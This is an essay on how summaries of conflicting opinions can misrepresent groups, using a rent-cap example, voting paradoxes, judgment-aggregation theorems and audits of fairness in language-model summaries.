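# Fair summaries of opposing views, and why a combined text can satisfy no one

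## What a summary of opposing views is supposed to do

A summary is a short text that keeps what matters most in a longer one. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) adds that it serves a particular user and task. News stories are relatively easy to summarize because each normally gives one version of events. Conflicting opinions are harder. Councils that collect comments on a plan, citizens' assemblies (panels of residents who meet to draft policy proposals) and survey researchers have to condense many opinions into a page or a paragraph, and they increasingly leave the drafting to language models.

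Suppose a town council proposes to limit yearly rent rises to 3 percent, and a hundred residents write in. Sixty are tenants, who all want the cap. Rents went up 9 percent last year, their wages did not, and they would feel safer asking for repairs if a landlord could not respond with a steep increase. The other forty are landlords, who all oppose any cap. Their costs grow by more than 3 percent a year, and they expect a cap to leave no money for repairs. Someone has to tell the council, in one sentence, what residents think. This example is simpler than real cases, where tenants also disagree with each other, but it is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

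### Copied sentences and new ones

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. The program labels each sentence 1 for keep or 0 for drop, and the sentences labeled 1 become the summary. An abstractive summary is new text that the program writes word by word from the source. Zhang and colleagues show both for a news article about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda's plan to walk on top of a moving 400-foot observation wheel in Florida. The extractive version is three of the article's own sentences, one of which still begins with a stray "Tough challenge:". The abstractive version combines facts from across the article in three sentences and reads much better. Extractive summaries are usually faithful to the source but tend to repeat themselves and jump between topics, while abstractive ones usually flow better but may contain things the source does not.

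Language models shifted summarization towards writing new text. They already generate text word by word, so they can summarize from a plain instruction, whereas older systems first needed training on pairs of documents and summaries. Language models are less suited to selecting sentences. The common workaround is to reword the selection task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which *Scaling Up Summarization* (2024) calls nearly unfeasible for extractive summaries. The available data already favored new text. Most benchmark collections contain human-written summaries but no sentence labels, so builders of extractive systems had to construct the labels themselves, typically by adding sentences one at a time as long as the word overlap with the human summary kept rising. By 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, most summarization studies used language models and the field concentrated on abstractive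 summaries.

The change matters for a dispute because a newly written sentence can express a view that nobody in the dispute holds. An extractive summary of the hundred letters could leave out the landlords altogether, which would be bad, but every sentence in it would still come from one of the letters. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault common to both kinds of summary, "opinion smoothing", in which many distinct opinions are merged into a single sentiment. According to the paper, when the inputs contradict each other, the summariser adds a coherence that the material lacks, and the result can "project a consensus that does not exist".

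### Reports, joint statements and slates

Part of the confusion comes from the word "summary" itself, which people use for three different products.

A report of opinions describes what different people think, including where they disagree. Its reader is often an outsider, such as the council. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is about reports of this kind, which turn large numbers of free-form comments into summaries policymakers can use.

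A joint statement is written in the name of a whole group, and its drafters want the members to agree to it. The best-known system for writing one is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants write their opinions, a language model drafts many candidate statements, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

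Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a forerunner of that system, and one of their examples shows how much a joint statement can differ from a report of people's views. They asked three people whether to lower speed limits on roads. One said yes, because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's candidate statement opens with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and then turns to stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speed. In a report, that opening would misstate the first person's view and part of the second's, but a joint statement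 proposes a shared position and should be judged by whether all three would endorse it.

A slate is a small set of statements, chosen so that each part of the group has a statement that represents it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) treat each statement as a complete viewpoint and match every participant to exactly one. With a hundred residents and five statements, each statement represents twenty people, so the sixty tenants would get three statements and the forty landlords two.

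Counting only one statement per person can change which slate wins. Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent two people. Each person has a statement that fits exactly, worth 3 to that person and 0 to the other, and two blander statements are worth 2 to both. If each person adds up the value of the whole slate, the bland pair wins by 4 to 3. If only the person's own statement counts, the specific pair wins by 3 to 2. Fish and colleagues chose the second method because they expected the first to fill slates with "vague, inoffensive statements", which would tell a reader little about who thinks what.

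A slate can protect a minority even if no single statement on it bridges the divide, whereas a joint statement has to bridge it in one text. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They also point out that there was no clear definition of what it means for a voting rule to find common ground, and they propose one.

### Accepting a description and agreeing with it

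A landlord can read that sixty tenants want a rent cap because rents have risen faster than their wages, accept this as a correct description of the tenants' views, and still think the cap is a terrible idea. Stakeholders, the people whose opinions a text summarises or whom the summary affects, can make two separate judgements about the text. Acceptance as accurate is a stakeholder's judgement that the text describes their own position correctly, while agreement is the judgement that what the text says is right.

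The idea that opponents can share a description is older than language models. Under the original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors try to present ideas and facts so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". The opponents of an idea are obviously not going to agree with the idea. They can agree to the wording of an article about it, because who believes what is a question of fact even where the belief itself is not. (The policy concedes that some people will accept nothing except a forceful statement of their own view.)

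Political theorists have a more demanding version. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, split a political position into values, beliefs about what a policy will do, and a preference for one option. In their example, a dispute over a road through rainforest in northern Australia, one group put the local community's need for access first (a value), thought the road served it best (a belief), and so wanted the road kept open (a preference). People can disagree at all three levels and still reach what they call meta-consensus: they recognise the disputed values as legitimate, accept the disputed beliefs as credible, and agree on what the choice is about.

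To accept a summary as accurate, a landlord only has to admit that the tenants have the fears it describes, not find those fears credible. The three levels are still useful for checking a report. "Tenants for, landlords against" covers only preferences, and a council that wants to know whether better data on repair costs would change anyone's mind also needs to know what each side believes.

Researchers do not always ask about the judgement they seem to be interested in. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asks raters four questions: how far the summary reflects their perspective, how much useful information it has, whether it is balanced, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. None of these questions is about agreement. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate each statement separately for agreement and quality, but a well-written statement may still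 misdescribe the reader's view. Even "reflects my perspective" is ambiguous, since a tenant could rate an accurate summary poorly because half of it is about landlords. This problem mostly disappears with slates, because a statement that accurately captures a person's whole view is nearly the same as one the person agrees with.

Whether a summary does its job also depends on who is asked. Researchers have traditionally scored a summary by its similarity to a human-written one, as a stand-in for what readers want. In *Fairness for both Readers and Authors*, Chhikara, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) argue that when the source material is posts and comments, the people who wrote them are stakeholders too, because a summary gives visibility to the posts it includes. The council wants to learn what residents think, while the landlord wants to find his own view in the text, so testing whether the council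 is satisfied won't show whether he found it.

### The rent cap, summarised five ways

Here are four bad sentences that the council might receive, and one good one, with the residents who would give each kind of approval.

| Sentence | Who accepts it as accurate | Who agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents support the 3 percent cap because rents have outrun wages. | Tenants | Tenants |
| Residents want yearly rent rises held to about 6 percent. | Nobody | Nobody |
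| Residents want housing that is fair and affordable for everyone. | Nobody can call it false, but it describes no one's position on the cap | Everyone |
| Tenants and landlords agree that a cap should come with money for repairs. | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sixty tenants support the cap because rents have outrun their wages; forty landlords oppose any cap because their costs rise by more than 3 percent a year. | Everyone | Nobody, taken as a whole |

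The sentence about support for the cap attributes the view of sixty people to all hundred. A tenant who checks only her own position will find nothing wrong, because it misrepresents only the landlords. Other summaries distort views more crudely, by omitting a side, or more subtly, by understating it. Fairness measures are meant to quantify this distortion.

Nobody who wrote in asked for a 6 percent cap. It is the midpoint between the proposed 3 percent and last year's 9 percent. The tenants think rents would still rise faster than their wages, and the landlords reject any cap. Averaging is the simplest way to arrive at a position nobody holds, but settling each claim separately by majority can also lead to one. A 6 percent cap would be a respectable proposal and might even win a vote, but it is inaccurate to describe it as something residents already want.

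The error in the sentence about repairs is harder to notice, because both sides did bring up repairs. The tenants expected the cap to make it safer to ask for them, and the landlords expected it to leave no money for them. The summary turns these opposite predictions into a false consensus, an agreement that it implies but the sources do not contain. This may do more damage than the wrong number, because a council might still argue about the 6 percent figure but may consider the matter settled if it reads that the two sides have agreed.

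A summary could also say that residents want fair and affordable housing for everyone. All hundred residents would endorse it, but the council wouldn't learn what they think of the cap. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, raises the worry that, with large groups, a system that optimises for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

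Only the majority's sentence, then, is unfair to one side while suiting the other. No one supports the 6 percent figure or the imaginary deal. A hundred people would accept the vague sentence, but none of them would have bothered to send it in.

Unlike the vague sentence, the accurate one includes every resident's position, but no resident holds all the views in it, since nobody both supports and opposes the cap. It is still limited, because it counts only the people who wrote in, not the whole town, and a landlord who cares mostly about repairs could fairly complain that it leaves out his reason. The difference between the two sentences is awkward for research, because a study that measures only agreement will rank the vague sentence higher, while one that measures only whether people accept a summary as accurate will probably rank the accurate sentence higher.

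### Why the evidence comes in several kinds

No single method covers the whole table. Mathematical proofs establish what a procedure for combining opinions can or cannot guarantee, however good the writing is, but not how often real summaries go wrong. An audit, which compares a summary with its sources, can show that landlords wrote 40 percent of the letters and got 10 percent of the text, but not whether any landlord minded. Finding that out requires asking them, and ratings by the people who hold the opinions are the closest thing to a test of whether they accept a summary as accurate. Experiments in which groups vote on a joint statement measure agreement, or sometimes just a preference for one draft over another, so a statement can score high without describing anyone's views. Simulations of selection rules show what a rule would do to a minority of a given size, provided that the simulated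 preferences resemble real ones. Records from working platforms come from people who chose to take part and often care about the outcome, which is a great advantage over paid raters but also means that nobody can be sure the participants represent anyone else.

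## Proofs that a group's combined position can belong to nobody

The 6 percent position on rents came from splitting a difference, so nobody held it. Majority voting can also produce a position that no member of the group holds, even though more than half the group supports each claim in it. There are two kinds of proof of this. In one, the combined position makes sense but has no supporters. In the other, it contradicts itself, so nobody could sensibly hold it. Both concern point-by-point aggregation, which means settling each claim separately, for instance by majority, and joining the results into one position. Elections do this openly, and a summary does it too if its writer sorts letters by topic and reports what most people said about each.

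### Three residents and a three-sentence summary

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when people vote in several elections at once, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. Their smallest example has three voters, who each pick a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative. One votes DDR, one DRD and one RDD. The Democrat wins each office by two votes to one, so the outcome is DDD, which nobody voted for.

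The same thing can happen to three residents who write to their council about housing.

| | Rent cap | Yearly inspections | Public repair fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Carla | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Ana opposes the repair fund because her taxes would pay for it, Ben opposes inspections because he finds them intrusive, and Carla opposes the rent cap because she expects it to drive landlords out of town. A summary that follows the majority on each point would read: "Residents support the rent cap. They want yearly inspections of rented homes. They also want a public fund for repairs." No resident holds all three views, but checking the summary against the letters one sentence at a time would miss this, because two of the three residents agree with each sentence.

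With so few voters, four other combinations also get no votes, so DDD only ties for last place. A second example, with 13 voters, removes the ties. Its winner is RDD, a Republican president with a Democratic senator and representative.

| Combination | Votes | Offices on which it matches RDD |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 3 | 2 |
| RDR | 3 | 2 |
| RRD | 3 | 2 |
| DDR | 1 | 1 |
| DRD | 1 | 1 |
| RRR | 1 | 1 |
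| DRR | 1 | 0 |
| RDD | 0 | 3 |

The candidates in RDD each win their office by 7 votes to 6, but RDD is the only one of the eight combinations that no voter chose. This can't happen with fewer than 13 voters.

### Direct and indirect support

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker explain how a combination can win when nobody votes for all of it by separating two kinds of support. Voters who choose the whole combination support it directly, while voters who differ from it on one office support it indirectly by helping it win the other two.

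Counting office by office is equivalent to a points system in which the combination with the most points wins. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every office on which they match and subtracts one for every office on which they differ. With three offices, a ballot is worth 3 points to its own combination, 1 point to each combination that differs on one office, −1 to each that differs on two, and −3 to its opposite. So one full supporter counts as much as three people who each disagree with the combination on a different office, and nobody can tell from the official result which kind of support it received.

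A combination's total, Q, has a direct part C and an indirect part I. For DDD the formula is

Q = C + I = 3n₀ + (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

Here n₀ is the number of DDD votes minus the number of votes for its opposite, RRR. The other three terms are the same differences for the combinations that differ from DDD in one office: DDR minus RRD, DRD minus RDR, and RDD minus DRR. The formula for any other combination works the same way. For RDD in the 13-voter example, the direct part is 3 × (0 − 1) = −3, and the indirect part is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The total is 3, the highest of any combination, even though the direct part is negative.

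DDD wins exactly when n₀ + n₁ + n₂ + n₃ is greater than twice the largest of n₁, n₂ and n₃. If DDD has no more direct votes than RRR, so that n₀ is zero or less, DDD can win only if the three indirect terms are all positive and fairly equal. In the 13-voter example, the sum is −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is more than 4. If the same indirect support were split 4, 1 and 1, the sum would still be 5 but would have to exceed 8, so another combination would win.

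In a pile of letters, the risk is greatest when many people each depart from the majority view on just one point and the departures are spread evenly over the points. The sixty tenants and forty landlords could never produce a position that nobody holds. All the tenants take the same side, so a majority count on each point reproduces the tenants' letter, which is unfair to the landlords but is a position that sixty people hold. Positions that nobody holds come from groups without clear camps, where a summary may look much less contentious.

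### Why it takes three points

The full paradox can't happen with two yes-or-no questions. If more than half the residents want the cap and more than half want inspections, at least one resident must want both. With three questions, the majorities may have no member in common, because each can leave out a different third of the group.

This problem gets worse as a summary gets longer. If a different tenth of the residents objects to each of ten sentences, every sentence has 90 percent support, but nobody accepts all ten. In general, a summary with k claims is only certain to match at least one person's views if more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports each claim.

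A milder version can occur with two questions. Suppose one voter chooses DD, two choose DR and two choose RD. D wins each office by 3 votes to 2, but the combination DD comes third out of four. Brams and colleagues found a case of this in the US House of Representatives in 1993, when members voted on President Clinton's budget in August and on the North American Free Trade Agreement in November. Both passed. Only 18 percent of members had voted for both, while 36 percent had backed only the trade agreement and 32 percent only the budget. A summary that described the House as supporting the budget and free trade would be right about each vote but would match the votes of fewer than one member in five.

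The full paradox can also occur with only two questions if people may abstain. In an example with 15 voters, a Democrat wins each of two offices by 6 votes to 5, so the combined result is DD, although nobody voted for DD. Six voters chose a Democrat for one office and left the other blank. This seems closer to real correspondence than the examples without abstentions, since people who write to a council usually mention what bothers them and skip the rest. If a summary writer counts only the people who mentioned each topic, even a two-sentence summary can combine views that nobody holds together.

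### The California ballot of 1990

In November 1990 Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, on subjects from alcohol taxes to term limits. Brams and colleagues had images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County that showed how each person voted on every proposition. Eleven propositions passed in the county, and no voter was on the winning side of all 28.

This is less impressive than it sounds, as the paper points out, because 28 yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways. Even if no two voters had answered alike, more than 99 percent of the combinations would have received no votes. Anyone who abstained on even one proposition also had no chance of matching the winning combination, and between 7 and 16 percent of voters abstained on each. The most common choices were to abstain on everything (1.75 percent of voters) and to vote no on everything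 (1.72 percent). Following all of the *Los Angeles Times*'s recommendations came fifth, with 0.29 percent.

Almost any long list of specific claims would fail the test of whether somebody holds all of it, so a better test for a long summary is whether some other whole position had far more support than the one that came out on top. Three environmental measures on the same ballot make that comparison possible, because there are only eight combinations of yes and no. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives the counts. Proposition 130 would have restricted logging and borrowed $742 million to buy redwood forests, Proposition 148 would have paid for water projects, and Proposition 149 for parks and other recreational areas. In Los Angeles County, the forest and park measures passed, and the water measure narrowly failed, with 42.2 percent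 for it and 43.8 percent against.

| Forests, water, parks | Ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 430,807 | 25.8% |
| no, no, no | 422,916 | 25.3% |
| yes, no, no | 129,729 | 7.8% |
| no, yes, yes | 128,153 | 7.7% |
| yes, no, yes (the county's result) | 99,176 | 5.9% |

The remaining ballots either had one of the other three combinations, each less common than these, or left at least one question blank. The county's result came fifth out of the eight combinations, and Brams and colleagues call it a "dubious" compromise. The ranking also depends on how blanks are treated. If a skipped question counts as half a vote for each answer, "yes" to all three wins easily.

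I expect a summariser would turn the county's result into something like "voters want to protect forests and parks but are wary of spending on water". That describes about one voter in seventeen. Half the voters were either for all three measures or against all three, and the mixed result appeared because the water measure fell 1.6 percentage points short. The summary is still believable, and a reader could easily think of reasons for it, perhaps that forests are irreplaceable or that water projects have a bad name.

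The county's mixed result never took effect, because voters across the state decided the measures. Ballotpedia's *California 1990 ballot propositions* lists all three as defeated, which matches one of the two popular positions in Los Angeles, "no" to all three.

### When the points depend on each other

Wanting forests and parks but no water projects is logically consistent. The second kind of proof deals with claims that constrain each other, where majority votes on each claim can produce a contradiction. Legal scholars first noticed this in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, extended it to any group that must reach a decision and give reasons for it, and called it the discursive dilemma.

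One of their examples is a company owned by its three employees, who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
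| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| In favor | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each employee reasons correctly, voting no because they find one condition unmet. But a majority accepts each condition, so anyone who knew only that would expect the group to give up the pay rise. A summary could accurately report the majority view on each condition by saying that employees consider the danger serious, believe the guard would work and can afford to lose the rise. Readers would naturally infer a consensus for giving up the rise, even though the summary never states one and all three employees reject the idea.

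The same problem arises when a group combines numerical estimates. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
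| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

A report that gave the panel's "typical" estimates of output per worker, number of workers and GDP would contain an arithmetic error that no expert had made. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third, but the panel's median output per worker times its median number of workers is 2,756 billion, while its median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages don't match either, since 103,000 times 30 million is 3,090 billion, which differs from the average estimate of GDP.

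### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining views, whether it uses majorities, averages or something else, can avoid this problem if it has to meet the six conditions in the table. The first three concern how the rule treats people and claims, and the last three concern what the group's combined position has to be like.

| Condition | In plain words | For someone summarising letters |
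|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any mixture of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are coherent. | The council has to take the letters as they come. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which opinion. | A landlord's letter counts as much as a tenant's. |
| Systematicity | The verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the same rule applies to every claim. | If a majority is enough for one sentence, it is enough for all of them. |
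| Completeness | The group accepts each claim or its negation. | The summary may not say that a point is open. |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its negation. | The summary doesn't contradict itself. |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts. | Readers may draw the obvious conclusions. |

The theorem applies whenever the claims under discussion include at least two independent claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation, "not both". The proof uses a group of three people. The first accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both" therefore have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that claims with equally many supporters get the same verdict, so the group has to accept all of these three claims or reject them all.

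If the group accepts all three, deductive closure makes it accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it rejects all three, completeness makes it accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. It must then accept P, which it has also rejected. The rule therefore fails in both cases. It also fails for larger odd-numbered groups, formed by adding pairs of people, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, because each pair adds one supporter to every claim. With an even number of people, the same profile gives "P and Q" and "not both" equal support, so the group has to accept both, which is a contradiction, or neither, which violates completeness.

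The proof does not assume majority rule, so it also covers rules that require two thirds and even rules that adopt the minority's view. Dietrich and List prove a similar result, under slightly different conditions, for judgments with more than two possible values, such as estimates or grades. They note that the problem also arises when software merges databases or combines the inputs of several AI agents.

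The theorem shows that any such rule will fail for some set of opinions. A single failing set is enough to prove this, so the theorem doesn't establish how often failures occur.

### The ways out and what they cost

Since no rule meets all six conditions, every group that produces coherent positions gives up at least one of them, whether or not it notices. List and Pettit discuss which ones a group could give up.

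A group can settle the premises first, by majority, and then derive the conclusion. This gives up systematicity, because the group no longer votes on the conclusion separately, but it lets the group explain its decision. The three employees, however, would give up a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep. Someone also has to decide which claims are the premises, and people disagree about that. A person who is certain that the pay loss is unacceptable may reason backwards and conclude that the danger can't be so serious. Dietrich and List add that in a complex system such as the economy or the climate there may be no clear line between basic quantities and derived ones, and the group's answer will depend on where someone draws it.

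Deciding the premises first also gives people a reason to misstate their opinions. Employee 1 thinks the danger is serious but wants to keep the rise. If she says the danger is minor, the premise that it is serious loses its majority and the rise stays. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List prove that any rule nobody can manipulate has to settle each question from the opinions on that question alone, which is what led to the contradictions.

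Alternatively, the group can vote only on the conclusion. The employees then keep their rise, as they all want, but the group has no reasons to give, since a majority rejects each reason for keeping it. This may not matter for a one-off decision, but it matters a lot to a court or a council that has to justify itself. A summary that gave only the conclusion would also leave out most of what the letters were about. The group could instead keep the conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises, but then it has to choose which one.

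Giving up completeness seems the most natural choice for a text. The group takes a position only on claims with very strong support and leaves the others open. List and Pettit report that this guarantees consistency if, for k claims, each accepted position has the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the group. As with the long summary above, so few people then dissent on each claim that at least one person accepts everything in the combined position, and that person's opinions are consistent. For the employees' four questions, the threshold is more than 75 percent, and only the verdict against giving up the rise passes.

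With more claims, the threshold soon approaches unanimity. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, show that if the group must also accept whatever follows from its position, then under otherwise similar conditions the only rule that treats everyone equally is to accept exactly what everybody accepts. A group that follows this rule will often have nothing to say, which List and Pettit call "a state of suspended animation". But the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whom Dietrich and List quote, thinks completeness is a "strong and unnatural assumption", since neither people nor groups need an opinion on everything. For decisions, I find the worry about having nothing to say stronger, because the employees either get the rise or they don't. For summaries, Gärdenfors is surely right, because a summary can include the sentence "Residents disagree about this."

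The problem also goes away in two other cases, though they matter less for summaries. One is when the group hands the decision to one person, whose opinions are at least coherent. The other is when an odd number of people can be arranged from left to right so that, on every claim, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's position is that person's position, which means it is consistent and somebody holds it. Disputes that run along a single line are therefore fairly safe to summarise point by point. Ana, Ben and Carla can't line up this way, because whoever stands in the middle would have to agree with the majority on everything, and none of them does.

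Other rules compare whole positions instead of separate claims. One picks the position that most people share in full. Another, which computer scientists have developed as belief merging, picks the consistent position with the smallest total distance from everybody's views. These rules avoid contradictions, but the nearest position may still belong to nobody. For the three residents, "yes" to everything differs from each person's view on one point, a total of three. Ana's position differs from Ben's on two points and from Carla's on two, a total of four.

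### How much of this applies to a written summary

Despite the word "paradox", the winning combination can be a strong compromise. Brams and colleagues are careful to say that even when it is nobody's first choice, most voters wouldn't necessarily prefer another one. If Ana cares about all three points equally, she would rather have the combined package, which she dislikes on one point, than Ben's or Carla's, which she dislikes on two. The same goes for Ben and Carla.

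*Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) proves that whenever the combined result is nobody's first choice, every voter might prefer its exact opposite. This can happen because each voter dislikes at least one part of the result, and that part may matter more to them than all the others together. If Ana hates the tax for the repair fund more than she values the cap and the inspections together, she would rather have none of the three, and Ben and Carla may feel the same about the parts they dislike. With three or more proposals, no method that decides each one separately by the same rule and treats all voters equally can rule this out.

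The votes don't show which case applies. List and Pettit (2004) point out in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a person's set of judgments shows which package they like best but not how they rank the others.

The problem is harder still when people's preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another. Brams and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons to hold the inmates, but who would rather have neither than longer sentences in overcrowded jails. The voter can't express that condition when voting on each measure separately. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that when some voters have such linked preferences, majority voting can produce a result that everyone ranks last.

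A letter has an advantage over a ballot here because Ana can write that she would accept the fund if landlords paid for it, or that the tax would ruin the whole plan for her. A summary that reduces her letter to two yeses and a no leaves out the information needed to tell the good compromise from the disastrous one.

The contradictions are easier for a text to avoid, because it can say who thinks what. Instead of the incoherent "The employees accept all three conditions and reject the conclusion", it can say "All three employees want to keep the rise: one doubts that the guard would work, one thinks the danger is minor, and one can't afford the loss", which is coherent and accurate. List and Pettit's theorem is about a group that states a single position, and a report of opinions doesn't have to present one. The theorem applies to a report only when its writer drops the attributions and starts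 sentences with "residents think", which is very common in summaries and makes them shorter.

Adding numbers to each claim doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the council reads that two thirds of residents want the cap, two thirds want inspections and two thirds want the fund. That is true of Ana, Ben and Carla, but it would also be true if two residents wanted all three measures and the third wanted none. Adopting the whole package would completely satisfy a majority in the second case, but nobody in the first. To distinguish the two cases, a report has to include which opinions occur together, for example that no resident wants all three measures and that each wants a different pair.

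Summarizing letters adds a further problem because, unlike ballots, they don't come with a fixed list of questions. Whoever writes the summary decides what the points are, and might treat "inspections and repairs" as one topic or two. That choice can determine whether the majorities overlap, just as the choice of premises can determine the employees' pay. A language model also makes such choices, usually without listing them, so a resident who finds that the summary matches nobody's view may be unable to tell which step went wrong.

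The theorem applies most directly to joint statements. Even then, a statement can succeed without being anyone's first choice if every member can accept it. Drafters therefore need to know what each member would refuse. Rules such as the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no coalition has enough weight to block, address this question. Drafters can also leave a point out, though every omission makes the statement more like the sentence about fair and affordable housing for everyone.

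## Audits that compare summaries with their sources

Most audits of summaries sort the sources into groups, such as tenants and landlords or left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers, and measure how much of the summary comes from each group.

The early audits examined summaries made of sentences copied from the source. In 2018 Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh worked with tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, grouped by the author's gender, and tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, grouped by party. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, presented FairSumm, a program that considers only selections of posts that meet a fairness requirement and looks for the one with the best combined score for coverage (how much of the source's content appears in the summary) and variety. These methods were meant to be fair to the people who wrote the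 posts, and *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) pointed out that whether readers would find the results fair was still debatable. According to Aghaebe and colleagues, later researchers also check whether a summary covers the different opinions, not only the different social groups.

### Proportional representation

The usual standard is proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the sources. For every group g,

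share of g in the summary = share of g in the sources.

If sixty tenants and forty landlords write letters of the same length, a ten-sentence extractive summary should take six sentences from tenants and four from landlords. An exact match is often impossible, so auditors allow some tolerance. Under a common rule, also used in guidance on employment tests, a group is underrepresented if it gets less than 0.8 times its share of the sources. The landlords need at least 0.8 × 40 = 32 percent of the summary, so three sentences out of ten would be too few.

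Giving each side half the space is also defensible, and a council that wants to understand the arguments on both sides might prefer it to a proportional split. Proportional splits favor the side that sends more letters. If a landlords' association persuaded its members to send 500 copies of the same letter, the tenants' share of the summary would fall from 60 to 10 percent, although nobody had raised a new point.

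### The first audit of newly written summaries

Proportional representation is easy to check when each sentence of a summary comes from one letter. In an abstractive summary, one sentence may draw on twenty letters and share few words with any of them. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated each group's share by comparing the summary with all of that group's text. They counted shared words, and also used two automatic measures of similar meaning, BERTScore and BARTScore. If both groups call a chair "good", the word can count toward both groups' shares.

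Their main measure is the share of summaries in which at least one group falls below the 0.8 threshold. Since that treats a narrow miss and a complete omission alike, they added an average shortfall. For r groups,

average shortfall = (1/r) × the sum over groups of max(0, source share − summary share).

If the landlords wrote 40 percent of the text and got 25 percent of the summary, the summary is unfair, because 25 is less than 32. The average shortfall is (0 + 15)/2 = 7.5 percentage points.

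The study tested nine models of the time, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2 and an early Claude, on six collections of tweets, reviews and transcripts. GPT-4's results were typical.

| Source material | Groups | Unfair summaries | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | positive, neutral, negative | 39% | 3.7 |
| Claritin tweets | men, women | 66% | 9.9 |
| Amazon reviews | one to five stars | 75% | 5.5 |
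| Election tweets | pro-Republican, pro-Democratic, neutral | 80% | 7.0 |
| Public debates | 2 to 10 speakers | 88% | 6.9 |
| Supreme Court arguments | 3 to 10 speakers | 97% | 4.6 |

The 97 percent failure rate partly reflects the number of speakers. A summary fails if it underrepresents any one group, so a summary of ten speakers has ten ways to fail. The average shortfall has the opposite weakness, since each of ten speakers has only a small share to lose. The Supreme Court summaries rank worst by failure rate but second best by average shortfall. Only results for similar numbers of groups are comparable.

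When the researchers counted shared words, 95 percent of a sample of human-written summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, against 68 percent for GPT-3.5. The paper concludes that the human summaries were even less fair than the model's, but with BARTScore they had slightly lower rates of unfairness on both Amazon and Yelp. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models). Annotators ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 percent of pairs and rated it as more informative and more faithful, although they found GPT's and Claude's texts more coherent. The study did not test fairness between groups, but a summary that leaves out more of its source can more easily leave out somebody's view.

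### When a proportional summary repeats itself

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that proportional representation ignores repetition in the sources. Suppose 67 percent of a product's reviews are positive and mostly about two topics, while 33 percent are negative and spread evenly over four others. A proportional summary has to give two thirds of its space to the first two topics, so it repeats itself and has less room for the complaints.

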